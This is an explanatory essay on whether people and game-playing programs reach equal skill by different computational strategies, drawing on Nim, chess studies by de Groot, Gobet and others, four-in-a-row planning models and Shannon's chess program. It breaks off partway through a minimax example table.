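# Do humans and machines reach similar competence by different computational strategies?

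## What does "same competence, different strategy" mean?

A computational strategy is the procedure a system uses to get from a problem to an answer, including what it represents, what it computes and in what order. Two systems can perform a task equally well using different strategies. For example, one person might find that 25 times 16 is 400 by multiplying column by column on paper, while another gets the same answer by noticing that four 25s make 100 and that 16 is four 4s. Cognitive scientists have long asked whether people and machines differ in this way, often using board games to study the question. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine some 200 million chess positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Nobody supposes that Kasparov examined nearly as many. As Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) note in *Time Spent Thinking in Online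 Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, researchers generally believe that expert chess and Go players search far fewer future positions than programs do.

Engines have since improved so much that one running on a home computer can reliably beat the best human players, but the question never depended on an even match. Psychologists who use a program as a model of the mind need it to work as the mind works. Good results are not enough because, as Pylyshyn points out in *What is Cognitive Science?*, a machine can often produce intelligent behaviour by means quite different from the ones people use. When it does, imitating the behaviour explains nothing about the people.

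### Competence and performance

Competence here means what a system can do under suitable conditions, and performance means what it does on a particular occasion or test. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin does not know the language.

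Psychologists who compare different kinds of minds try to design tests that separate a lack of ability from an obstacle to showing it. Babies drop their toys without apparent concern for gravity, which might be ignorance or might be poor control of their hands. When experimenters instead showed infants objects that seemed to float without support, the infants stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee cannot pronounce English words, so researchers raised one among people and taught it sign language; it picked up some vocabulary but never the grammar. Firestone wants comparisons between humans and machines to be designed with the same care, because constraints on how each takes a test can be enough to produce unequal scores. An image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list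 of labels while a person can answer freely, and it receives a uniformly sharp picture while the human eye sees sharply only at the centre of gaze.

Good scores can mislead too. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that successfully identified malignant skin cancers in photographs but relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Its score therefore overstated its ability to tell cancers from harmless growths by how they look.

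Firestone defines competence somewhat more broadly, to include the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Under that definition, two systems with different strategies could not have the same competence, because any difference in procedure would also be a difference in competence. Comparing strategies therefore requires separating ability from procedure.

In chess the usual measure of performance is the Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with a player's results and takes account of the opponents' ratings. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player leads another by D points, the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

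E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 0.64, and a lead of 400 points about 0.91. A rating applies to a particular pool of players under particular conditions. The chess server Lichess, which supplied the games for Russek and colleagues, keeps separate ratings for fast and slow games, and one person can be strong at fast games and average at slow ones. Two players with equal ratings get comparable results under the same conditions, but they may choose their moves differently.

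### What is computed, and how

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard way of separating competence from strategy. His 1982 scheme, as summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and what physical hardware runs the algorithm. Marr's example, outlined on the teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, was a cash register. At the top level, the machine performs addition, which is defined by properties such as that adding zero changes nothing and the order of the numbers does not matter. At the middle level, it adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. At the bottom level, wires and transistors carry out these steps. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm on very different hardware, while a computer,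 which adds in binary, computes the same sums by a different algorithm.

Competence belongs mostly to Marr's top level and strategy to the middle one, though the levels constrain each other. Marr (1976) held in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper with four levels rather than three, that the problem determines the nature of the computation, whereas the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. Brains and processors offer very different mechanisms, so it would not be surprising if they favoured different algorithms for the same problem.

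Pylyshyn named two ways in which systems can match. They are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure to get there. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence exactly. Each intermediate state of one procedure must have exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever the first procedure passes from one state to the next, the second must pass between the corresponding states. He also explains that weak equivalence tells us little about which procedure a system uses, because if one algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many others do too.

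Equal playing strength is a looser relation than weak or strong equivalence. Two chess players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so they are not even weakly equivalent, but their choices turn out about equally well.

### Two ways to win at Nim

The simple game of Nim illustrates the distinction. Players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5 objects.

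One player, the searcher, looks ahead. The positions that can arise from the current one, connected by legal moves, form the *game tree*. Here the starting position has twelve branches, because a player can take up to three objects from the first pile, four from the second or five from the third. A move by one player is a *ply*, and search depth is counted in plies. This game lasts between three and twelve plies. The *branching factor* is the number of moves to consider in a typical position, and it determines how fast the tree grows. With 35 moves in every position, a figure often given for chess, looking four plies ahead means considering about 1.5 million lines of play.

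The full Nim tree contains 431,128 different games, but most of them run through the same positions in a different order, and only 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 distinct positions exist. The searcher labels each position once, working back from the end. The empty table is a loss for the player to move, since the opponent has just taken the last object. Any other position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. (Chess programs use a relative of this rule, called minimax, that works with scores.) Eighteen of the 120 positions are losses for the player to move. Of the twelve moves available from 3, 4 and 5, only taking two from the pile of three leaves the opponent in one of those eighteen.

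The other player, the arithmetician, doesn't look at future positions. She writes the pile sizes in binary and marks each column 1 if it has an odd number of ones or 0 if it has an even number. This operation is exclusive-or, or "xor", and Nim players call the result the nim-sum.

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

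The nim-sum is 2, or 010 in binary, and her rule is to make it 0. Only the pile of three has a 1 in the twos column, so she takes two from that pile, which turns 011 into 001 and again leaves 1, 4 and 5.

The rule comes from Bouton's *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901). A move changes exactly one pile, so a move from a position with nim-sum 0 always makes the nim-sum nonzero. From any other position, a player can always bring the nim-sum back to 0 by finding the leftmost column in which it has a 1, choosing a pile with a 1 in that column, and reducing that pile to the size that gives every column an even number of 1s. The empty table has nim-sum 0, so a player who leaves 0 at every turn will be the one who empties the table.

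From 3, 4 and 5 both players win every time, against any opponent. Their moves need not reveal their different strategies either. Where several moves win, as with piles of 1, 3 and 3, the two might choose differently, but only because they break ties differently, and we could easily give them the same tie-breaking rule. They would then be weakly equivalent on every position they could win, even though the steps they take between input and output would have almost nothing in common.

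### What could tell them apart

Dawson's textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes how psychologists look beyond outputs to unintended by-products of the processing, such as delays and mistakes, which depend on the procedure used.

Time is the most obvious of these. If the piles are ten times as large, at 30, 40 and 50, the number of positions rises from 120 to 64,821, while the number of binary columns rises only from three to six. If each step takes a fixed time, the searcher now needs more than five hundred times as long and the arithmetician about twice as long. Saul Sternberg applied this reasoning to human memory in the 1960s. He showed people lists of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. Answers took longer as the lists grew, which suggested that people scan the list. If they stopped on finding the digit,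 they would on average get through only half of the list before a "yes", so each extra digit would delay "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers. Sternberg found the same delay for both. He concluded that people scan to the end of the list even after they have found the digit, which the answers alone could not have shown.

Timing evidence has weaknesses. A searcher who had worked out all the labels beforehand and memorised them would answer at once, as a pocket calculator may do with a result that its makers stored in advance. Buller also argues that timing can favour one theory of human processing over another only if each kind of computational step corresponds to a definite kind of brain state. That seems right, because without some such link the same step need not take the same time twice, and we couldn't predict response time by counting steps. Timing evidence therefore depends on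 assumptions about hardware, which is a reason to combine it with other evidence rather than drop it.

Errors can be more specific evidence of strategy. Suppose a Nim player chooses her moves by binary arithmetic but habitually overlooks the twos column. With piles of 2, 1 and 1, she will think she has lost, although she could take the pile of two and win two plies later. A player who searches three plies ahead will find that win, but he will make mistakes in large positions where the game ends beyond his search depth. The two players might lose equally often but rarely in the same positions. Psychologists have used mistakes in this way to find out how people store what they read. Dawson cites Alan Baddeley's finding that people confuse words that sound alike in short-term memory even when they have only seen them in print, which suggests that the store is organised by sound. Researchers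 who compare people with machine vision use a statistic called error consistency, which measures whether two systems fail on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

Changing the rules can reveal which strategy a player uses. Suppose that nobody may take more than two objects at a time. The searcher deletes the forbidden moves, labels the positions afresh and plays perfectly. An arithmetician who keeps to her old formula again takes two from the pile of three. That move is still legal, but it now loses; the winning moves are to take two from the pile of four or one from the pile of five. Other rule changes reveal less. If taking the last object loses instead of wins, the old formula remains correct for most of the game, as the learning site Brilliant explains, and fails only when it would leave nothing but piles of one. From 3, 4 and 5 the first move is the same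 as before, so an observer couldn't tell the two players apart until the last few turns.

An example from Pylyshyn shows why altered conditions matter. A sealed box sends out electrical pulses, and an observer notices that a double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order is reversed. One could build a model that reproduces this perfectly and still know next to nothing about the box. The box transmits English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If it were given French or German words instead, the pattern would disappear with no change to the wiring. Similarly, both Nim players take two from the pile of three because of how Nim works, and any perfect player would do the same, however it was built.

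Where possible, the best way to compare strategies is to look at the steps themselves. A programmer can read a program's code or record what a neural network computes along the way. With people, the nearest equivalent is to have them think aloud. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did this with a puzzle in which letters stand for digits, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, and the solver is told only that D is 5. From one person's commentary they charted 238 successive states of knowledge, inferred 14 rules that led from one state to another, and wrote a program that used those rules. Dawson reports that the program accounted for about 80 per cent of the person's chart. This is far stronger evidence of a shared procedure than a shared solution would be, though it comes from one solver and covers only what he could put into words.

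### How finely to describe a procedure

"The same procedure" has a clear meaning only relative to a level of detail. Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when given those numbers and 126 when given 6. It might multiply (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) and add n, or it might form the same product and add 2n − n. The results agree for every n. Flanagan was inclined to accept both accounts as explanations of the machine. Buller replies that they describe different sequences of states, so at most one can be true of it. Buller is right about the two accounts as written, but "forming the product and then adding the number" correctly describes both versions, and at that level they are one procedure.

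The two Nim players can be redescribed in the same way. An *evaluation function* is a rule, or a trained network, that scores a position without looking any further ahead. The nim-sum is a perfect evaluation function, so the arithmetician can be described as searching one ply, evaluating the twelve resulting positions and picking the one that scores 0. The searcher looks up to twelve plies ahead and needs an evaluation function that recognises only an empty table. It is true that both players "search and evaluate", but this description hides the differences that made them worth comparing.

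Defining a strategy in too much detail is also a problem. On Dawson's account, strong equivalence requires the same algorithm and the same basic operations for running it. He quotes Pylyshyn's view that devices with different basic operations cannot in general execute identical algorithms directly. By that standard, a brain and a silicon chip will hardly ever share a strategy, so the definition largely settles the question before anyone runs an experiment. Researchers can instead investigate how detailed a description can become before it no longer fits both systems.

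In chess, two systems can fit the same description and still compute their moves differently. Russek and colleagues use the term heuristic search both for the leading chess engine Stockfish and for psychological models of human players, because each looks ahead through a tree of moves and scores the positions where it stops. They were comparing shallow with deep search over millions of games, so they could ignore how a player decides which position to examine next. The shared term therefore leaves open how many positions each examines, which ones, and what goes into the score. Stockfish scores positions with a neural network, while a human expert relies on, among other things, a memory of familiar groups of pieces, known as chunks.

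## How do people choose a move?

In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position, asked them to find the best move, and wrote down what they said as they thought. The players ranged from amateurs to grandmasters of world-championship class. From their commentaries he could count how many first moves each player considered, how many positions they mentioned in all, and how many plies deep they looked.

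*Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) reports a repeat of the experiment with 48 Swiss players, using one of de Groot's own positions. In the table below, experts have Elo ratings of roughly 2000 to 2200, one grade below masters. Class A players are rated roughly 1800 to 2000, and Class B players 1600 to 1800. Elo ratings did not exist in de Groot's time, so his groups match these only approximately. Move quality is scored from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one.

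| Group | Players | First moves considered | Positions mentioned | Mean depth (plies) | Longest line (plies) | Minutes | Move quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot: grandmasters | 5 | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| De Groot: masters | 2 | 8.0 | 93 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| De Groot: experts | 5 | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| De Groot: class players | 2 | 6.0 | 43 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
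| Gobet: masters | 12 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Gobet: experts | 12 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| Gobet: Class A | 12 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Gobet: Class B | 12 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 16.7 | 2.5 |

De Groot's grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 positions in just under ten minutes. Deep Blue could have examined more than 100 billion in that time. De Groot's experts considered about as many first moves as the grandmasters and looked nearly as deep, but chose much worse moves. He concluded that the grandmasters' advantage lay mainly in how they perceived a position. He judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

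The psychologist Dennis Holding, who believed that stronger players do search more, argued that de Groot's groups might have been too small to detect the difference. Gobet's larger sample partly supports him. Mean depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points, close to the 0.5 that Neil Charness had found in 1981 among players rated up to about 2000. But neither the number of positions players mentioned nor the length of their longest line reliably increased with strength. The longest line of all, at 23 plies, came from a Class A player who, Gobet suggests, kept going because he could not judge the positions he was reaching. Masters considered about half as many first moves as Class A players, and they tended to go straight back to a move they had just examined, while weaker players jumped between moves.

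The very best players may even search less than somewhat weaker ones. Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes to find a move in tactical positions. Players rated around 2200 searched 52 positions on average, to a mean depth of 5.1 moves, whereas an international master and a grandmaster searched 23, to a depth of 3.6. Two players are too few to establish a trend, though de Groot's grandmasters also searched less than his two masters.

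Players may dismiss some moves at a glance without mentioning them, so all these counts are minimums. The counts also depend on the position. In the one Gobet used, a knowledgeable player could see that White was winning by looking no more than nine plies ahead, so masters had little reason to search further. Neither problem could explain a gap of more than a billionfold between a grandmaster's count and Deep Blue's.

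### From pattern to move

If strong players examine few positions, they may see more in each one. De Groot tested this by showing players a position for a few seconds and asking them to rebuild it from memory. In experiments of this kind, masters and grandmasters put nearly all the pieces back correctly, experts about 72 per cent, Class A players about half, and novices about a third, or eight pieces.

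In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) asked three players, ranging from a master to a novice, to reconstruct positions from memory after looking at each for five seconds. When the same pieces were arranged at random, every player placed only three or four correctly. The master's better memory was therefore specific to the kinds of arrangement that occur in chess.

To find out what he was remembering, Chase and Simon also had players copy a position that stayed in view. They treated the pieces a player placed between glances at the original as one group. In the memory task, they used long pauses to tell where one group ended and the next began. These groups are the chunks introduced earlier, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it.

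But when Gobet and Simon pooled many experiments in 1996, they found that experts do remember random boards slightly better than novices. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains why this small difference matters. An expert who remembered positions only by large-scale descriptions, such as the name of an opening, would have no advantage on a random board, whereas one who knows thousands of small patterns would have a slight advantage because a few of them turn up by chance.

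Chase and Simon's theory also explains how remembering patterns helps a player choose a move. Suppose a player recognises a file, or column of squares, with no pawns on it. The pattern brings to mind a move that often works in such positions, putting a rook on the file. The player imagines the move and recognises patterns in the resulting position, which bring to mind replies for the opponent. The player can therefore continue the line without working through every legal move. Recognition also helps the player judge the position at the end of the line and decide whether to stop. Patterns thus supply the candidate moves for a selective search and much of its evaluation function.

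Masters' mistakes provide some evidence for this account. Saariluoma gave players positions in which two sequences led to checkmate, a familiar one and a shorter, less familiar one. Masters usually chose the familiar one. A player relying on calculation alone would have had no reason to prefer it.

Holding pointed to evidence that experts store positions in long-term memory faster than the original theory assumed. The theory held that a person needs about eight seconds to store a new chunk there. Everything a player recalled after a five-second look would then have to come from short-term memory, which holds only a few chunks.

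Gobet and Simon repaired the theory by proposing that common chunks grow into larger structures, called *templates*. A template contains slots for details that vary from game to game, such as the location of a particular piece or smaller chunk. Experts can fill a slot much faster than they can learn a new chunk, so they can store a whole position in a few seconds. Templates are also linked to plans, evaluations and other templates. For example, a template for a middlegame from the Caro-Kann Defence may be linked to one for an endgame that often follows, so a player can think about the transition without calculating each move. Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) suggests that templates also help players look ahead by compensating for details that fade from their mental image of the board.

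The theory implies that masters should remember positions as a few very large chunks, and later experiments support this. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) found that masters used much larger chunks than the one master in the 1973 study. When reconstructing positions on a computer display, masters have placed as many as 15 pieces as a single chunk, and players mostly placed no more than three chunks in all. A real board may have hidden chunks this large, because players have to stop to pick up more pieces, and the pause looks like the end of a chunk.

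Templates could increase or reduce search. They help players find moves quickly, which makes it easier to look further ahead, but they also provide evaluations, which make looking ahead less necessary. Gobet proposes that players learn the moves first and the evaluations later, so search would grow as they improve and then shrink near the top. This fits Saariluoma's results, but they give the theory little support because it allows search to rise or fall with skill.

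### Recognition or search?

Both sides in the dispute accept that chess players recognise patterns and look ahead, but they disagree about which explains more of the difference in strength between players. Holding emphasised search, together with evaluation and general knowledge. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that his theory lacked key mechanisms that pattern recognition could provide.

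Reducing thinking time can help separate the effects of recognition and search. If recognition is fast and search is slow, a player who relies mainly on recognition should lose little strength when given less time. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined matches in which Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, typically about six grandmasters. His results were only slightly below his tournament standard, although he had much less time for each move. They concluded that recognition plays a much larger part than look-ahead in chess at this level.

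Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected in 2003 that the analysis did not include how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet supplied this information the same year in an unpublished reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. With four more matches included, Kasparov's median performance corresponded to a rating of 2682, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76, compared with 0.50 when their ratings are equal. The matches therefore show that Kasparov remained extremely strong, but they give only a rough idea of how much strength he lost.

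Chabris and Hearst had better data on the effect of time. They took rapid games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where top grandmasters averaged less than 30 seconds a move, and compared them with classical games between the same players at about three minutes a move. The tournament also included blindfold games, in which the players could not see the position, played at about the same speed as the rapid games. A chess program checked every move, and a move generally counted as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

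The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The rapid and blindfold rates each differed statistically significantly from the classical rate, but not from each other. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that search matters more than Gobet and Simon had claimed. They also doubted that a player could work out which specific move to make from recognising a small chunk, and suggested that the ability to visualise positions was part of the missing explanation.

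Gobet answered that theories based on recognition also predict some loss when players have less time. Cutting thinking time to a sixth had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5 per cent, which he thought too little if search were the key to skill. He also questioned the measurements. A program that looks for blunders finds gross tactical errors, whereas grandmasters often lose by accumulating small ones. The statistical test assumed that errors were independent, but one blunder may make another more likely, and a few players could have made most of the blunders. In blindfold games, players may have chosen safer moves.

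These criticisms of the measurements are reasonable, but the size of the loss does not favour recognition, contrary to Gobet's claim. A game tree grows so quickly that searching many more positions adds little depth. A player who considers three moves in each position must search six times as many positions to look about 1.6 plies further ahead. With 35 moves in each position, the same increase adds only half a ply. Even someone who relied entirely on search might therefore lose little strength with a sixth of the thinking time. Less thinking time also gives players fewer chances to recognise patterns in the positions they imagine, so reduced search may not be the only cause of a loss of strength. Kasparov's matches are ambiguous in the same way.

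Chabris and Hearst called the question of which mechanism dominates "currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless". Evidence from thinking time alone seems unable to resolve it, but the commentaries of Gobet's Swiss players test it more directly. A player's rating accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in move quality, and for 18 per cent after Gobet adjusted for how deep each player looked and how many positions he mentioned. Something beyond the search they reported therefore helped stronger players choose better moves. Recognition is a good candidate, but the experiment did not measure it, and unreported search could account for some of the difference.

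Gobet has also built a computer model, SEARCH, that uses recognition at every step of look-ahead. With 150,000 chunks, roughly the number he attributes to a grandmaster, templates generate 62 per cent of the moves it considers, chunks 23 per cent and general rules of thumb 15 per cent. These figures are the model's predictions, not measurements of grandmasters, but they show why there may be no single answer to whether a player "recognised" or "searched for" a move.

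### Measuring look-ahead in a simpler game

Chess is hard to use for a more exact test because psychologists have struggled to build cognitive models that predict individual players' moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) presents such a model for a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so players have plenty of room to improve by looking ahead.

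The model is a heuristic search with some human limitations. Its evaluation function gives each position a value V by counting patterns on the board. In simplified form,

V = centre advantage + Σ wᵢ × (own patterns of type i − opponent's patterns of type i) + random noise.

The patterns are two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three pieces that need one more square, and a completed four. Each weight wᵢ is the value of one type of pattern to a particular player. The full model also adjusts the weights according to whose turn it is, because a player with three pieces in a row can win immediately on their own turn but may be blocked on the opponent's.

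The search starts by evaluating the position after every legal move and discarding, or *pruning*, moves that score too far below the best. It then follows the best line found so far, adds the possible replies at the end, and revises the earlier values, assuming that each side will choose its best move. For example, if Black has two candidate moves with values of 2.3 and 1.8, the search explores the first. If White has a reply that lowers that move's value to 0.3, the search explores the second move next. After each such step, there is a fixed chance that the search will stop. When it stops, the model plays the move with the highest value.

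Before each search, the model also randomly leaves some patterns out of its evaluation. These omissions represent lapses of attention and can lead the model to prune a winning move. With a small probability, the model skips the search and moves at random. The researchers fitted ten parameters to each person's moves, including the pattern weights, the pruning threshold and the rate of overlooked patterns. They defined planning depth as the length of the line that the model rated best for both players when it stopped searching.

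Forty people played one another without a time limit. The model correctly predicted about 41 per cent of the moves that it had not been fitted to. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and found that, to predict people's choices well, it had to evaluate patterns, search a tree of possible moves and overlook some patterns. Observers who knew the game could tell its moves from human moves only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

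As the Nim players showed, two systems can choose the same moves for different reasons. The researchers therefore also tested whether the model could predict how long people thought and where they looked. To predict response times, they added a rule that stopped the search once further searching was unlikely to change the decision. The correlation between predicted and actual times averaged 0.35, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. In a separate experiment with ten people, an eye tracker recorded which empty squares they looked at. The correlation between where they looked and the squares the model visited in its search was 0.54.

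The researchers traced the correlation to branches of the model's search that were sometimes seven moves deep. This makes it less likely that promising squares attracted people's eyes without any look-ahead. Neither result establishes that people follow the model's exact steps, but together they are better evidence of look-ahead than people's moves alone.

In the next experiment, 30 people practiced for five sessions, and their playing strength rose by about 90 Elo points. According to the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer lapses of attention for 46, while their pattern weights became slightly less accurate. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time does not explain the deeper planning.

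The researchers found a similar increase in planning depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. These users also improved their pattern weights, perhaps because they started with less accurate ones than the laboratory participants. In another experiment, people with up to 20 seconds for each move planned further than those with 5 or 10 seconds, as one would expect if the model measured look-ahead. But they did not play better because, according to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning.

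The finding that planning depth increases with expertise is more reliable than the depth estimates themselves. The fitted model usually gave a depth of four to six moves, more than participants reported and more than earlier studies had found. One reason is that the model stops searching at random, often after its choice has settled, whereas people stop more sensibly. When the researchers changed the stopping rule, the estimated depth fell but still increased with expertise. Later moves in the model's plan are also less certain than earlier ones, so a depth of six does not mean that a person clearly pictures six moves.

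Gobet's *Searching for answers* (2023) credits the study with showing that players search more deeply as they improve, but notes that the game, four-in-a-row, is relatively simple. This limits how far the finding applies to chess. People start four-in-a-row with a fair idea of which patterns are valuable, while chess players need years to learn many of the valuable patterns in their game. Pattern recognition may therefore explain more of the difference between players in chess than in four-in-a-row.

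Recognising patterns also seems to help in four-in-a-row. Practised players were better than newcomers at rebuilding positions from memory, particularly the patterns that the model uses to evaluate positions. The researchers suggest that people who recognise these patterns more quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead.

### Playing a game for the first time

These studies all involve people who know the game or are gaining experience with it. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do before they have had any practice. Its experiments included more than 1,000 participants and 121 games, nearly all of them new to the players. Most of the games involved getting a certain number of pieces in a row, but they varied in board size and rules. For example, some counted only diagonal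 lines, some let one player place two pieces on the first turn, and in others the first player to complete a line lost.

Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks one ply ahead. It scores each legal move for progress towards the player's own line, for blocking the opponent's line, and for closeness to the centre:

value = 2^(own progress) + 2^(progress blocked) + 2^(closeness to centre).

For example, making three in a row adds 2³ = 8 points to a move's score if the player needs more than three to win. Stopping the opponent from making three adds about 5.7, because the model gives attack slightly more weight than defence. The model then chooses a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. It doesn't examine the opponent's replies.

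To evaluate a whole game, the model plays it against itself a few times and averages the results. The first player's expected payoff is the proportion of games they win minus the proportion they lose. If the first player wins three of six simulated games, loses one and draws two, the expected payoff is (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33. A payoff near zero suggests that neither player has an advantage.

In one experiment, 238 people estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw and, if it did not, how likely the first player was to win. They had read the rules but had never played. The researchers compared the payoffs implied by these answers with the predictions of several models. One model, the Expert Gamer, is based on the model of van Opheusden and colleagues and searches about five plies deep. Another used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores moves by simulating many games and is common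 in game-playing programs. The table gives R², the proportion of variation in human judgements that each model explained.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.81 |
| Expert Gamer | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.60 |
| Intuitive Gamer that always picks its top-scoring move | 0.53 |
| Random moves | 0.47 |

When the researchers split the participants into two halves, one half's judgements explained 82 per cent of the variation in the other's. The Intuitive Gamer therefore predicted people's average judgements about as well as other people did. People's judgements also agreed moderately well with the results of perfect play (R² = 0.62) across the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate those results.

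The model does this with very little computation. In simulated games, it was about 700 times faster than the Expert Gamer and evaluated about 500 times fewer positions. It was nearly 40,000 times faster than Monte Carlo tree search and evaluated almost 10,000 times fewer positions.

The estimate that people simulate about six games is indirect. The researchers chose that number because it made the model's judgements vary about as much as people's did. With more simulations, the model's answers would become too consistent. But people may also disagree because they value different moves or interpret "reasonable" play differently, which would make the estimate too low. When the researchers allowed simulations to stop before the end of the game, the best estimate fell to about four. Participants also had at least a minute to think and an on-screen board for trying out moves, so they may have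 done some of the simulation there.

Another experiment tested the models on 9,892 moves that 302 people made while playing one another at a selection of 40 new games and tic-tac-toe. On average, the Intuitive Gamer assigned these moves about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did. It predicted moves best in 37 of the 41 games, out of three models that included random play. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games in which a player who completed a line lost. Models that looked further ahead did about as well near the end of a game, perhaps because people find it easier to look ahead when fewer moves remain.

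These results support the idea that people use shallow look-ahead in new games. However, the Expert Gamer searches deeper than the Intuitive Gamer and also evaluates the whole board, while the Intuitive Gamer considers only the effects of a possible move. The researchers therefore tested a version of the Intuitive Gamer with deeper search, and it too matched people's payoff judgements less well than the original. The participants also were not complete beginners, since anyone who has played tic-tac-toe knows that it helps to extend one's own line and block the opponent's. It is unclear what would replace those rules in a less familiar kind of game.

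The two studies together do not show that people begin by looking one ply ahead and reach five or six with practice, because their depth figures are not on the same scale. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated depth by fitting a model to each person's moves, while Collins and colleagues compared a few models with fixed search settings. This difference remains even though the 4-by-9 game is among the 121 that Collins and colleagues used. To find out how quickly look-ahead develops, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first game onwards and fit one model throughout.

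## How do chess and Go engines choose a move?

Claude Shannon (1950) worked out how to make a computer play chess at a time when few computers existed. His paper, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, drew on De Groot's study of chess masters.

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, began by ruling out perfect play. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that worked through a million of these lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate who stands better. Shannon suggested this evaluation function:

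f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM.

Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for three kinds of weak pawn, and M stands for legal moves. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, Black has an extra pawn, and White has 35 legal moves to Black's 28. If all else is equal, White's score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.7, or 1.7 pawns.

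Shannon described two ways to search. A *type A* program considers every legal move to a fixed depth. Programmers now call this *full-width search*. A *type B* program follows only the promising moves until the position is stable.

Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at a million positions a second. The search would also stop at arbitrary points. If the last move it examines is White taking Black's queen, the program counts White as a queen ahead, even when Black can take White's queen in reply. The master in one of de Groot's sessions had considered only 16 lines, between one and nine plies long, and 44 positions in all. Shannon wanted a type B program to be selective in a similar way. It would give priority to checks, captures and attacks, and become stricter about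 which moves to include as it went deeper.

But he did not think a program should copy people for its own sake. Computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising things, so he thought they should calculate more than people do. He argued for selection because the tree grows a thousandfold with each pair of moves, so even a little selection saves a great deal of work.

### Searching every move without examining every position

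Type A turned out to need much less computation than Shannon supposed. We can see why in a tree where White has three moves and Black has two replies to each. The numbers are scores for the final positions, and higher scores are better for White.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |
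| C | 0 | 7 | 0 |

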